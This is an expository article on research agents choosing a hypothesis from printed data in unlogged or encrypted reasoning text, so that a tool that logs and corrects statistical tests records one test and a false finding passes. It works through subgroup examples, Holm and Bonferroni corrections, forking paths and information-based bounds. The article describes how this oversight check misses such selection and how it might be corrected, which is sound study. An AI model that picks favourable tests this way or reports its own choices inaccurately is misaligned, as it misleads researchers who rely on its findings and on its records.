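# Hypothesis selection in a language model's reasoning text that a log of statistical tests does not record

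## How a research agent reads data, reasons and runs a logged test

A research agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and reports a finding. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. Because an agent can easily run a great many statistical tests, some designers send every test through one approved tool, which records each test in a test log and applies a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows. But an agent can also read the data and choose the hypothesis that looks best before it calls the tool, in which case the log records the test but not how the agent chose the hypothesis.

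Suppose an agent receives data from a clinical trial with 20 subgroups of patients. For each subgroup, it computes the average outcome under treatment minus the average under placebo, and it prints the 20 differences as a table. It writes in its reasoning that subgroup 14 looks promising. Then it calls the test tool once, for subgroup 14, and the tool returns p = 0.01. The log accurately records one test. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, so the tool compares 0.01 with the usual threshold of 0.05, and the agent reports that the treatment works in subgroup 14.

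### The loop, step by step

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces more text, usually on the provider's servers. The harness is the program that sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer.

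The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names an action. Bolin's sample call is a shell command that prints a text file, and an agent can print the rows of a dataset in the same way. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model sends a final message.

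The only information the model has about the trial is in its context window, the stretch of text that it can process in one call. Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with the full text of the old one. Once the agent has printed the table, the 20 differences are therefore part of the input to every later call, including the call in which the model writes the test request. The agent can use the table without a separate lookup that would leave a trace. When the text of a long session exceeds a limit, however, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of these is encrypted, so an early table could keep influencing the agent through an item that the researcher cannot read.

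Developers also teach these systems to read data before testing it. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a hypothesis-testing agent on 3,851 worked analyses written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each follows a fixed plan, with a basic look at the data first, then a detailed look at distributions, missing values and correlations, then a check of assumptions, and only then the choice of method. They have a good reason for this order. In one of their cases, GPT-5.4 noticed extreme outliers but still ran a linear regression, and reported an association that a rank-based test does not support. An agent that tested without first looking at the data would presumably make more such errors. But their software environment returns data summaries, diagnostics and p-values to the model through one channel, as "observations", so a printed average reaches the model in the same way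 as a formal test result.

The table below follows the subgroup example through the loop. "Transcript" means the harness's record of messages, tool calls and outputs.

| Step | In the example | Record and where it sits | Test log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The researcher asks whether the treatment works | Request, in the transcript | No entry |
| File reading | The agent opens the trial file | Command and visible rows, in the transcript | No entry |
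| Printed output | 20 differences enter the context window | Code and table, in the transcript; a script on disk if the agent saved one | No entry |
| Reasoning text | The model writes that subgroup 14 looks promising | Often only a summary or an encrypted block | No entry |
| Tool call | The agent requests a test of subgroup 14 | Request, in the transcript | One test |
| Result | The tool returns p = 0.01 | Output, in the transcript | p-value and threshold |
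| Report | The agent announces an effect in subgroup 14 | Final message, in the transcript | No entry |

### What the records contain

The sentence about subgroup 14 is the most direct evidence of the choice, but it is in the reasoning text, the record that outsiders have most trouble obtaining. OpenAI's developer documentation explains that its hosted models produce reasoning tokens (words or word fragments) that take up space in the context window and are billed, but that the interface does not return them. A developer can opt in to a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a similar arrangement. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the readable summary, and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, omit it unless the developer asks for it. The interface always returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning,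 which the developer passes back unread so that the model can continue from it.

A summary of the agent's reasoning is a secondhand account. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but it may leave out a remark that one row of a table looks promising. A researcher can't rely on telling the agent to copy its reasoning into the report, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes open-weight models that provide their raw reasoning text in a field separate from the summary. Even the raw text may not state what determined the agent's choice of hypothesis.

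The transcript holds more than the reasoning summary. In Bolin's sample, one round of the loop leaves a reasoning item with a short summary and an encrypted part, then the command, then the command's output in plain text. Anyone who kept the transcript of the trial analysis could find the table of 20 differences and see that it came before the test. This would show that the agent had the numbers in its context, but not that it chose subgroup 14 because of them. It might have picked the subgroup from the medical literature and printed the table as a routine check.

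Code is even weaker evidence. A saved script that loops over 20 subgroups shows what the agent computed, but not which result it noticed. If the agent typed the calculation straight into an interpreter, the folder may contain no script.

Research agents differ in how much of their work they leave on record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditing agents checked several research agents' claims against the material each had left behind. One research agent, Kosmos, had left 50 separate bundles of executed notebooks, memory transcripts and output files, while a plain coding agent had left a single unstructured folder of interaction logs, code, data and figures. The autonomous agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) follows stricter rules. It commits its plans before running the experiments that use them, keeps append-only records of every model request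 and response, and marks each claim as exploratory or not. The subgroup example has nothing quite like this mark, although a finding picked from a table of 20 would ordinarily count as exploratory. However, the agent keeps these records itself, so the mark is reliable only if the agent accurately reports how it arrived at the claim.

### Error rates for one test and for many

A null hypothesis is a precise claim that there is no effect, here that the treatment does not change the average outcome in subgroup 14. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. A researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most a threshold α, by convention 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and a procedure's false positive rate is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when it is true.

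Gunsilius and colleagues require a valid p-value to satisfy Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α when the null hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. They define an analysis as a statistical model together with the null hypothesis being tested, and the guarantee assumes that nobody used the data to choose the analysis. Dropping some patients or recoding the outcome gives a different analysis, because the null hypothesis then concerns a different population or quantity.

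An analysis with several tests has more than one error rate to control. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. For m independent tests of true null hypotheses at threshold α, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^m. Sargsyan (2025) calculates in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that this is over 64% for 20 tests at the 0.05 threshold and over 99% for 100. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. If V of R findings are false, it is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where the maximum prevents division by zero when there are no findings. A researcher with 40 findings and a false discovery rate of 5% should expect roughly two of them to be false. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% is more lenient than controlling the familywise error rate at 5%, and it leaves more power to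 detect real effects. On null data, where every effect is zero and every finding is therefore false, the two rates are equal.

The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise error rate by dividing the threshold α by the number of tests, m. Each test then has at most an α/m chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of these chances, which is α, even if the tests are not independent. Multiplying each p-value by m and keeping the threshold at α is equivalent.

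Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, gives the rule in a line: sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the j-th with α/(m − j + 1). That short form leaves out a detail that matters, which is that the procedure stops at the first p-value that fails. Take four tests and α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Bonferroni | Holm |
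|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Do not reject | Reject |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Do not reject | Do not reject; stop |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | Do not reject | Do not reject |

Holm's procedure does not reject the fourth hypothesis, even though its p-value is below its own threshold, because the third p-value was above its threshold. The thresholds can loosen at each step without raising the chance of a false positive above α. Suppose that k of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, it has tested at most m − k others, so the threshold at that point is at most α/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/k or less, and the chance of that is at most k × α/k = α.

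### Why designers charge for every test, and where the charge fails to reach

Both corrections need the number of tests, m. A human analyst can misremember m or leave out nonsignificant tests, and an agent can do the same on a larger scale. Sargsyan imagines a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. About 100 will look significant at the 0.05 threshold even if every null hypothesis is true, and reporting only those 100 would make the run look productive.

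Sargsyan's remedy is to have the program, rather than the agent, count the tests. A single function, testHypothesis, runs the experiment, receives the p-value, updates an error budget and returns the verdict. The agent cannot get a verdict any other way, and the function updates the budget whether the test succeeds or fails. Because the agent thinks up hypotheses as it goes, their total number, m, is unknown at the start, so the threshold for each new test comes from an error budget spread over the sequence of tests. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, this method kept the false discovery rate near 1%, against a target of 5%, while a fixed threshold of 0.05 let it rise to 41%.

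A correction function counts only the tests sent to it, and an agent can choose which hypothesis to test by reading the data before it calls the function. Suppose the agent in the trial had sent all 20 subgroups through a tool that applies Bonferroni, and the smallest p-value was 0.01, for subgroup 14. The threshold would have been 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and subgroup 14 would have failed. It would also have failed under Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold. When the agent instead prints the 20 differences first and tests only subgroup 14, the threshold is 0.05, and the same p-value from the same patients passes.

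An agent can produce an invalid p-value without intending to cheat. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent studying the minimum wage that looks at data on teenagers and adults, sees a larger employment response among teenagers, and reports on teenagers. The agent may describe its analysis truthfully and compute the p-value correctly, but the p-value will in general still be invalid because the agent used the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. Some agents correct their own results for multiple tests. Gunsilius and colleagues find that this does not restore validity either, because the data also influenced which tests the agent corrects for.

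Besides the budget, Sargsyan's design requires validation data that the agent's code cannot read while the agent is developing a hypothesis. Sargsyan argues that correcting for the number of tests cannot fix a p-value that was already biased. A test log without such a barrier relies only on the tool calls.

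## When looking at data amounts to a comparison

An agent can print tables, plots and raw rows without affecting the p-value it later computes. The p-value becomes unreliable when the output influences which analysis the agent picks, and the feature that prompted the choice is partly the same chance variation that enters the p-value. In the trial, the patients in subgroup 14 who received the drug may have had better luck than those who received the placebo. That luck would make the printed difference large and the p-value small. If the agent picks subgroup 14 for its large difference, its choice of test depends on that luck, and the usual p-value formula does not account for this.

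### A definition

Write q for an analysis, p_q for the p-value that q gives on the data, and Q for the analysis that the agent chooses. The usual guarantee, Pr(p_q ≤ α) ≤ α, is for an analysis fixed in advance. Someone who reads an agent's report needs a different guarantee, because they see q only when the agent has chosen it. Gunsilius and colleagues write it as

Pr(p_q ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α,

which covers only the datasets on which the agent picks q. If the agent's choice is independent of p_q under the null hypothesis, this restriction changes nothing and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent picks q more often when p_q is small, small p-values are too common among the reported ones, and the guarantee can fail.

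Uncharged selection occurs when the choice and the p-value depend on each other in this way and neither the threshold nor the p-value is adjusted for it. The dependence can also make p-values too large, which reduces power but doesn't add false positives. For example, an agent that distrusts striking results might avoid the subgroup with the largest difference.

Other writers define the problem more broadly. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, points out that classical theory assumes an analysis chosen independently of the data, but analysts often draw plots and compute descriptive statistics before they choose. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, consider any method at risk if the researcher decides what to test after any interaction with the dataset. One of their examples is principal component analysis, which finds combinations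 of variables that vary together. A researcher who uses it to form a hypothesis, and then tests the hypothesis on the same data, has used that data to choose the hypothesis even though they ran no earlier test.

In that example, whether the p-value is still valid depends on which columns the researcher analysed. If they included the outcome, the components partly reflect chance variation in the outcome. If the researcher analysed only the predictors and then regressed the outcome on one component, the standard p-value is still valid, because it holds for any predictor values chosen without using the outcomes.

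An agent can meet the definition without computing a p-value before it chooses. When subgroups have the same size and spread, the largest difference between treatment and placebo always has the smallest p-value, so an agent that scans the table for the largest difference finds the smallest of 20 p-values without computing any of them. A reader commenting on *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (Gelman, 2018) gives a similar example. Researchers compare three doses of a drug, look at the results by dose and sex, and notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose. They test only that difference, but they have informally compared all 15 pairs of the table's six cells.

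The definition doesn't require an intention to cheat either, as the minimum-wage example showed. Statisticians have long warned against choosing a test by inspecting the data. Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Auditing*, quotes Pearson and Chandra Sekar, who wrote in 1936 that studying a sample is "almost certain to reveal some feature, or features, which are exceptional" even when the data vary only by chance.

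### The forking-paths argument

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how a researcher who runs a single test can still have a multiple comparisons problem. A p-value is a probability over the datasets that the researcher might have obtained if the null hypothesis were true, so calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with each of them. The usual formula assumes the same test every time. If other data would have led the researcher to a different test, the chance of a significant result is an average over all the tests they might have run, each weighted by the probability of the datasets that lead to it, and the usual formula doesn't give this average.

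Gelman and Loken write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for all the choices in an analysis, such as which patients to exclude and which subgroup to examine. They distinguish four procedures. The last column of the table adds the number of entries each procedure would leave in a test log.

| Procedure | Notation | Same test on other data? | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fixed test | T(y) | Yes | 1 |
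| A test picked in advance from several | T(y; φ) | Yes | 1 |
| A test picked after seeing the data | T(y; φ(y)) | Not necessarily | 1 |
| "Fishing": J tests, with the best one reported | T(y; φ_j), j = 1, …, J | Yes, but perhaps another winner | J |

Gelman and Loken think that many researchers pick one test after seeing the data. When critics point this out, the researchers take it as an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one test. The reply is true, but it doesn't show that they picked the test in advance. A test log doesn't show this either, since it would contain one entry whether they picked the test before or after seeing the data.

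The most disputable premise is that the researcher would have made different choices if the data had been different. Nobody can observe this directly for a human researcher. Gelman and Loken concede that criticising a paper for what its authors would have done may seem unfair, but answer that anyone who reports a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred.

Gelman and Loken also have indirect evidence that the choice of comparison can depend on the data. Beall and Tracy reported in 2013 that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, and called the choice of days 6–14 standard practice in their field. In the same year and the same journal, Durante and colleagues published a study of fertility and voting that compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest.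 Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not fishing for a significant result, but argue that either rule would have looked obvious to a researcher whose data happened to favour it. With an agent, one can check whether the choice depends on the data by running the agent again on other data.

Not every fork in an analysis raises the error rate. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, describes a fork as an if-then rule whose condition depends on the sample, such as "take logarithms if the scores are skewed". He calculates that three such forks create eight potential tests and raise the false positive rate from 5% to 33.66%, which is the familywise error rate for eight independent tests. But the researcher runs only one of the eight on a given dataset. If the rules select a test independently of its p-value, the overall rate is an average of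 eight rates of 5%, which is 5%. The rate would reach 33.66% only if the forks always led to the smallest p-value and the eight tests were independent, which eight versions of one analysis are not.

### Twenty subgroups and one test

The subgroup example shows how much damage a single look can do. Suppose that the treatment has no effect in any of the 20 subgroups, that the subgroups contain different patients, so that their results are independent, and that the agent always tests the subgroup with the most extreme difference. That subgroup has the smallest of the 20 p-values. The recorded test therefore rejects exactly when at least one of the 20 tests would have rejected, so its false positive rate is the familywise error rate for all 20:

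1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The log contains one test at the 5% level, but the agent reports a false effect in 64% of trials. A p-value of 0.01 or less, like the one for subgroup 14, occurs in 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of trials with no effect in any subgroup. Mayo quotes the sociologist Hanan Selvin, who made the same calculation in 1957 for a researcher who examines 20 differences and tests one that "seems large enough to test".

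An agent may follow the data only part of the time. Suppose that it picks the most extreme subgroup with probability w and otherwise picks one for reasons unrelated to the data, such as the medical literature on other patients. The false positive rate is then w × 0.64 + (1 − w) × 0.05:

| Share of runs in which the agent follows the data (w) | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 35% |
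| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 0% | 5% |

Even an agent that follows the table in one run out of ten has more than twice the error rate that it claims.

The agent may also lean towards favourable results without always picking the best one. Gunsilius and colleagues work through a case with two analyses, in which the agent picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's own p-value. It picks the first analysis half the time overall, but 95% of the time when p is 0.05. Under the null hypothesis every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the chance that p is at most u, given that the agent picked this analysis, is

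(u − u²/2) / (1/2) = 2u − u².

At u = 0.05 this is 9.75%, nearly double the nominal rate. The increase is much smaller than in the subgroup example because the agent already picks this analysis in half of all datasets, and a favourable result can at most double that share.

### Objections

Gelman discusses a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women, tests it, and later tells critics that he made only one comparison. Gelman replies that multiple potential comparisons are a problem whenever the data affected the analysis. This is somewhat too broad, since the data can affect an analysis through features unrelated to its p-value. But it applies to this researcher, who chose men because of the pattern he then tested.

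A researcher might instead admit that different data would have led to a different paper, and argue that scientists should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this view, but answer that the researcher must then give up the p-value, because it no longer follows that a result this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

Others object that the researcher's intentions shouldn't change what the data show. Mayo attributes this argument to defenders of Dr. Hack, a fictional drug company chief who searches a failed trial until he finds a subgroup that benefited. She replies that the search changes how easily the method produces such a finding when the drug does nothing. We can see this without knowing Dr. Hack's intentions, because it depends on the pattern of which datasets lead to which tests. An agent has some such pattern whatever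 it intends.

Some who raise this objection would replace p-values with Bayesian measures of evidence. Mayo answers that searching can make those measures misleading too. In her example, a result found by searching lies 2.5 standard errors from zero, which makes the best-fitting alternative about 20 times as likely as the null hypothesis. A spurious posterior probability of 0.95 is then as easy to find as a spurious p-value. Gelman and Loken, who favour Bayesian methods, say that a proper Bayesian analysis has to use all the comparisons, not just the highlighted one.

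Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that an error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, however the researcher chose the hypothesis. He accepts that the rate rises when a significant result on any one of several tests would be enough to reject the same null hypothesis, reaching 14.3% for three tests at 0.05. But an agent that reports an effect in subgroup 14 has made a claim only about subgroup 14, and on Rubin's view the error rate for that claim is still 5%.

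The subgroup example shows why the two sides disagree. When no subgroup has an effect, the agent falsely reports subgroup 14 in only 64%/20, or 3.2%, of trials, because it usually picks another subgroup. Someone who cares only about subgroup 14 has no reason to object. But someone who reads whatever the agent reports will see a false finding in 64% of trials, and when the agent does pick subgroup 14, its test rejects the null hypothesis 64% of the time. A person who asks an agent whether a treatment works is normally in this second position, so the relevant error rate for them is the one conditional on the agent's choice of subgroup.

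### Hard cases

Suppose first that the agent sees all patients' outcomes pooled together, without the column that records who received the drug. It notices a long right tail and decides to analyse the logarithm of the outcome. If the drug changes nobody's outcome and the trial assigned it at random, the pooled outcomes carry no information about who received it. The agent therefore can't tell whether taking logarithms will make the difference between the groups look larger, so its choice is not uncounted selection. The choice would be uncounted selection if the agent had plotted the two groups separately and taken logarithms because that made the difference between them look larger.

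Residuals can be harmful or harmless depending on the model that produced them. A residual is the part of a patient's outcome that a model fails to predict. Say that an agent predicts the outcome from age alone, plots the residuals against 20 blood markers, and tests the marker that matches them best. Write e_i for the residual of patient i and x_i for the patient's value of a marker, measured from the average. If the marker is uncorrelated with age in the sample, the coefficient that it would get on being added to the model is

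Σ x_i e_i / Σ x_i².

This is also the slope of the line through the plot of residuals against the marker. The marker with the tightest pattern in its plot has the smallest p-value, so choosing it by eye amounts to choosing the largest effect relative to its standard error. If the markers are also uncorrelated with one another, the false positive rate is again about 64%. When a marker does correlate with age, the same reasoning applies to the part of the marker that age does not predict.

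Now suppose that the agent fits the full model, with age and all 20 markers, and reads those residuals. Least squares leaves residuals that have zero correlation with every predictor in the model, so none of the 20 plots shows a linear trend, whichever markers really matter. In matrix notation, with X for the predictors, β̂ for the estimated coefficients, e for the residuals and σ² for the error variance,

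Cov(β̂, e) = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = 0.

When the errors are normal, zero covariance here means the coefficients and the residuals are independent. If the error variance is also known, the p-value for each marker depends on the data only through that marker's coefficient. An agent that chooses a marker after reading these residuals then doesn't need to correct the p-value for that choice.

In practice the analyst usually estimates the error variance from the residuals, so residuals that happen to be small make every p-value smaller. An agent that ran tests only when the residuals looked small would get too many false positives among those tests. The protection also covers only a choice among the coefficients of the fitted model. If the agent drops a patient with a large residual and refits the model, the new coefficients depend on that residual.

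In another case, the agent prints all 20 subgroup means but then tests the subgroup that the study's codebook names as primary. If it would have tested that subgroup whatever the table contained, the choice doesn't depend on the p-value, and no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. But the transcript would look the same if the agent had checked the table first and kept to the codebook only because the primary subgroup looked good. A codebook written before the data arrived is better evidence that the choice was independent than the agent's later assurance, but it also has to specify the details of the test. Gelman and Loken find that a scientific hypothesis usually fits several statistical ones. For example, an effect in both sexes, an effect in only one, or a difference between the sexes could each be taken to confirm the same theory.

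If an agent looks at the data and tests nothing, the run produces no p-value and so no false positive. But the decision not to test can be part of a selective pattern. Suppose an agent considers only subgroup 14 and runs the test only when the difference is large enough to put the p-value below 0.5. When there is no effect, it tests half of all datasets. It still makes a false claim in 5% of datasets, but 10% of the tests in its log are false positives. To interpret the logged tests, a reader would need to know about the runs that ended without one.

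In the last case, the agent doesn't look at the data during the session. If its training data included published results from a famous dataset, the agent can choose an analysis that it already knows to be significant there. The choice then depends on the same accidents of the sample as the p-value, even though the transcript contains no table. Gelman and Loken make a similar point about people, saying that preregistration would be "close to meaningless" for the public data on elections and the economy that they know well. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some AI analysts recalled the published findings of a well-known study of football referees instead of analysing the data. Knowledge of results from a different group of patients would be harmless, because the accidents of that sample don't affect the new p-value.

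### P-hacking, HARKing and open exploration

P-hacking usually means trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value, and a test tool can penalize every attempt that goes through it. Selection in the reasoning text may leave only one entry in the test log, and the agent may be acting in good faith. The two overlap when an agent, to avoid the penalty, reads means instead of running tests. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that talk of p-hacking can lead critics to treat honest mistakes as cheating, and honest researchers to assume that their work is sound because they didn't cheat.

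Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had come first. HARKing misrepresents where the hypothesis came from, whereas uncharged selection is an error in the p-value. Either can occur without the other. An agent could write openly that it chose subgroup 14 from a table of 20 and still report p = 0.01 without a correction, which would be uncharged selection without HARKing. Another agent could test all 20 subgroups, apply the Bonferroni correction, find one that passes, and then falsely claim to have predicted it. That would be HARKing, but the p-value would be sound.

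The agent could instead report its exploration as exploration. It could show all 20 differences, say that subgroup 14 has the largest, and suggest a new trial, without claiming significance. Gelman prefers a similar approach, which shows every relevant comparison and ideally uses a multilevel model to estimate all the effects together and pull the noisy ones towards their common average. Exploration also finds real effects that nobody would have thought to look for. Another commenter on his post recalls a set of tumour samples in which the day of the biopsy had a strong effect, because the laboratory processed most samples the next day but left Friday's in the freezer until Monday.

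Gelman and Loken recommend following an exploratory study with a second one on new data, using a plan fixed in advance. They describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this after finding a large and significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Based on the first result, the second study had a better than 99% chance of finding the link again, but it did not, with a p-value of 0.59.

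## How large a correction an unlogged look requires

When a researcher knows how an agent chose its test, the correction is a short calculation. For an agent that always tests the most extreme of the 20 subgroups, p = 0.01 becomes about 0.18, the chance calculated earlier. Usually the researcher can't tell which rule the agent followed, so a safe correction has to hold for any rule it might have used. Statisticians can set this correction by counting the analyses the agent could have reported, or by measuring how much the agent could have learned about the data before it chose.

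### Counting the possible reports

A valid correction has to count the tests the agent would have run on other data as well as the one it ran. Suppose every analysis the agent could report, on any dataset, belongs to a list of K analyses that the researcher fixed in advance. Testing the chosen analysis at the Bonferroni threshold, α/K, then keeps the chance of a false positive at or below α, whatever rule the agent uses to choose.

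In the trial, K is 20 and the threshold is 0.0025. If the agent follows the table every time, its false positive rate is 1 − 0.9975^20, or 4.9%, so the correction is barely stricter than necessary. An agent that mostly ignores the table must meet the same threshold even though it does much less selection, so the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

K is hard to determine. If the agent can also choose among three outcomes, take logarithms or not, and keep or drop outliers, the 20 analyses become 240 and the threshold falls to about 0.0002. That count covers only the choices someone thought to list, and an agent that writes its own code can define new subgroups and outcomes as it goes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider this kind of accounting possible in simpler studies but often impractical in complicated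 ones.

Correcting by the count also controls false positives only across all the agent's reports together, not within each kind of report. Suppose an agent tests subgroup 1 by default and switches to subgroup 14 only when the p-value there is 0.0025 or less. If the drug does nothing, every report about subgroup 14 is a false positive, even at the corrected threshold. The overall false positive rate still stays far below 5%, because such reports come from only 0.25% of datasets. More generally, Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a factor of K can be too small for an analysis that the agent reports rarely and mostly when it is significant, and too large for one whose selection hardly depends on the data. They instead propose a separate correction for each analysis, which multiplies its p-value by a selection multiplier. This is how often the agent chooses the analysis on data at least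 as favourable to it as the observed data, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. They estimate it by rerunning the agent, for example on random subsamples of the data.

### Counting what the agent could have learned

The researcher can correct for an unlogged look without listing the possible analyses if there is a limit on how much the agent learns about the data. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and k bits can distinguish at most 2^k messages. If the agent's instructions and random numbers are fixed, it responds to each message with one analysis, so it can reach at most 2^k analyses. A threshold of α/2^k is therefore safe for the same reason as α/K. Bits from successive looks add up, even when the agent chooses its second question after reading the first answer.

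Smith states this result more generally, so that it also covers outputs with some randomness in them. Write y for an output and x for a dataset. His measure of leaked information, the expected log-distortion, then works out as

L = log₂ Σ_y max_x Pr(y | x),

and a test at threshold γ has a false positive rate of at most γ × 2^L. With 2^k possible outputs, no term in the sum exceeds 1, so L is at most k. If every dataset produces nearly the same distribution of outputs, the terms add up to little more than 1 and the correction is small, which is why noisy answers can reduce the price of a look.

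The table below applies the bound to the trial. The last column shows how many standard errors from zero a result must be to pass the threshold.

| What the agent learns | Bits | Correction factor | Threshold for α = 0.05 | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the data | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 | 0.025 | 2.2 |
| Which of 20 subgroups has the largest difference | 4.3 | 20 | 0.0025 | 3.0 |
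| Which three have the largest differences | 10.2 | 1,140 | 0.00004 | 4.1 |
| The sign of each of the 20 differences | 20 | About 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 |
| All 20 differences, at 10 bits each | 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁶² | 17 |

If the agent learns only which subgroup has the largest mean, the bound agrees with the count of analyses, and the correction is small enough to use. If the agent sees a printed table of 20 means, the correction is far larger. A mean given to three digits can take about 1,000 values, which is roughly 10 bits, so the table carries about 200 bits. The resulting correction factor of 2^200 is useless because it requires an effect 17 standard errors from zero, and hardly any real treatment effect is that large.

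A factor of 20 can be too small a correction for the printed table, because it assumes that the agent only looked for the largest number. The agent could also pool all the subgroups in which the treated patients did better and test the drug on those patients together. If the drug does nothing and the subgroups have equal size and spread, this test is significant at the 0.05 level in roughly 80% of trials, and at the corrected threshold of 0.0025 in roughly 20%. Smith gives a similar example with purely random data, in which an analyst keeps the features that predict a label better than chance and combines their predictions by vote. With about as many features as observations, the vote appears to be right 67% of the time, although its true accuracy is 50%.

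Smith also describes a more extreme case, in which the low-order digits of a single printed average encode the whole dataset. The analyst can then define a variable that equals 1 for values in the sample and 0 for all others. Its sample mean is 1, while its population mean is close to 0. He concedes that this seems contrived, and a research agent is unlikely to do it. The bound still has to cover this case, because it must hold however the agent behaves.

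The number of bits can also overstate the required correction because it includes information unrelated to the p-value. The pooled outcomes of all patients, without the treatment column, take many bits to print, but an agent can use them to decide whether to log-transform the outcomes without needing any correction. For a p-value, the bound is therefore practical only when the agent receives a very short answer, and an agent with ordinary access to the data receives far more.

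### How far selection moves the estimate

Selection exaggerates the estimated effect as well as the significance, and for the estimate there is a much gentler bound. It uses mutual information, which here is the amount by which knowing the data reduces the uncertainty about which analysis the agent will choose. Russo and Zou showed in 2016 that the average bias of the chosen estimate is at most

σ√(2I/n),

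where each candidate estimate is the mean of n observations with standard deviation σ, the errors are normal or have similarly thin tails, and I is the mutual information in natural-log units (one bit is about 0.69 of these).

If the agent always picks the largest of 20 equally good candidates, the data fully determine the choice, and I is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. For σ = 1 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.245. The actual bias is the expected maximum of 20 independent normal errors, which is about 0.187. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) finds that the bound has the right order of magnitude for this kind of search with any number of candidates.

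The bound is also smaller when the agent follows the data only some of the time. An agent that picks the largest candidate in one run out of ten, and otherwise picks at random, has an I of about 0.064. The bound drops to 0.036, and the actual bias is 0.019. Counting analyses would give a factor of 20 whether the agent followed the data every time or only some of the time. As long as the agent chooses one of the 20 subgroups, I cannot exceed the logarithm of 20, even if the agent read all 200 bits in the table.

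A researcher can use mutual information to limit how exaggerated an effect is, but needs a stricter measure of information to correct its p-value. Smith reports that with k bits of mutual information, the best known general limit on the false positive rate at threshold γ is (k + 1)/log₂(1/γ). For the largest effect among 20 subgroups, k is 4.3, and holding the rate to 5% would take a threshold of about 10⁻³², compared with 0.0025 from dividing 5% by 20. Even at k = 0, where the agent has learned nothing, the formula gives a threshold of about one in a million. Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when a look reveals a great deal on a few datasets, as long as it reveals very little on most. Those few can produce nearly all of the false positives.

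### Why similar analyses cost less than their number suggests

Chance errors are independent across the 20 subgroups but correlated across 20 versions of one regression on the same patients. Dropping an outlier or adding a covariate usually changes the estimate only slightly, so a lucky sample makes all 20 versions look good, and the agent gains little by choosing among them.

Biau measures the size of the correction with the Gaussian width, w, the expected maximum of the candidates' errors in units of the standard error, σ/√n. An agent that reports the largest estimate overstates the effect by σw/√n on average, and no other rule for choosing among the same candidates can produce a larger upward bias. In his simplest model, each error is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, so every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ. The shared part shifts all the estimates equally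 and doesn't affect which is largest, so the width is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent candidates. With 20 candidates, the bias falls from 0.187 if they are independent to 0.093 if their correlation is 0.75, which is about what three or four independent candidates would give.

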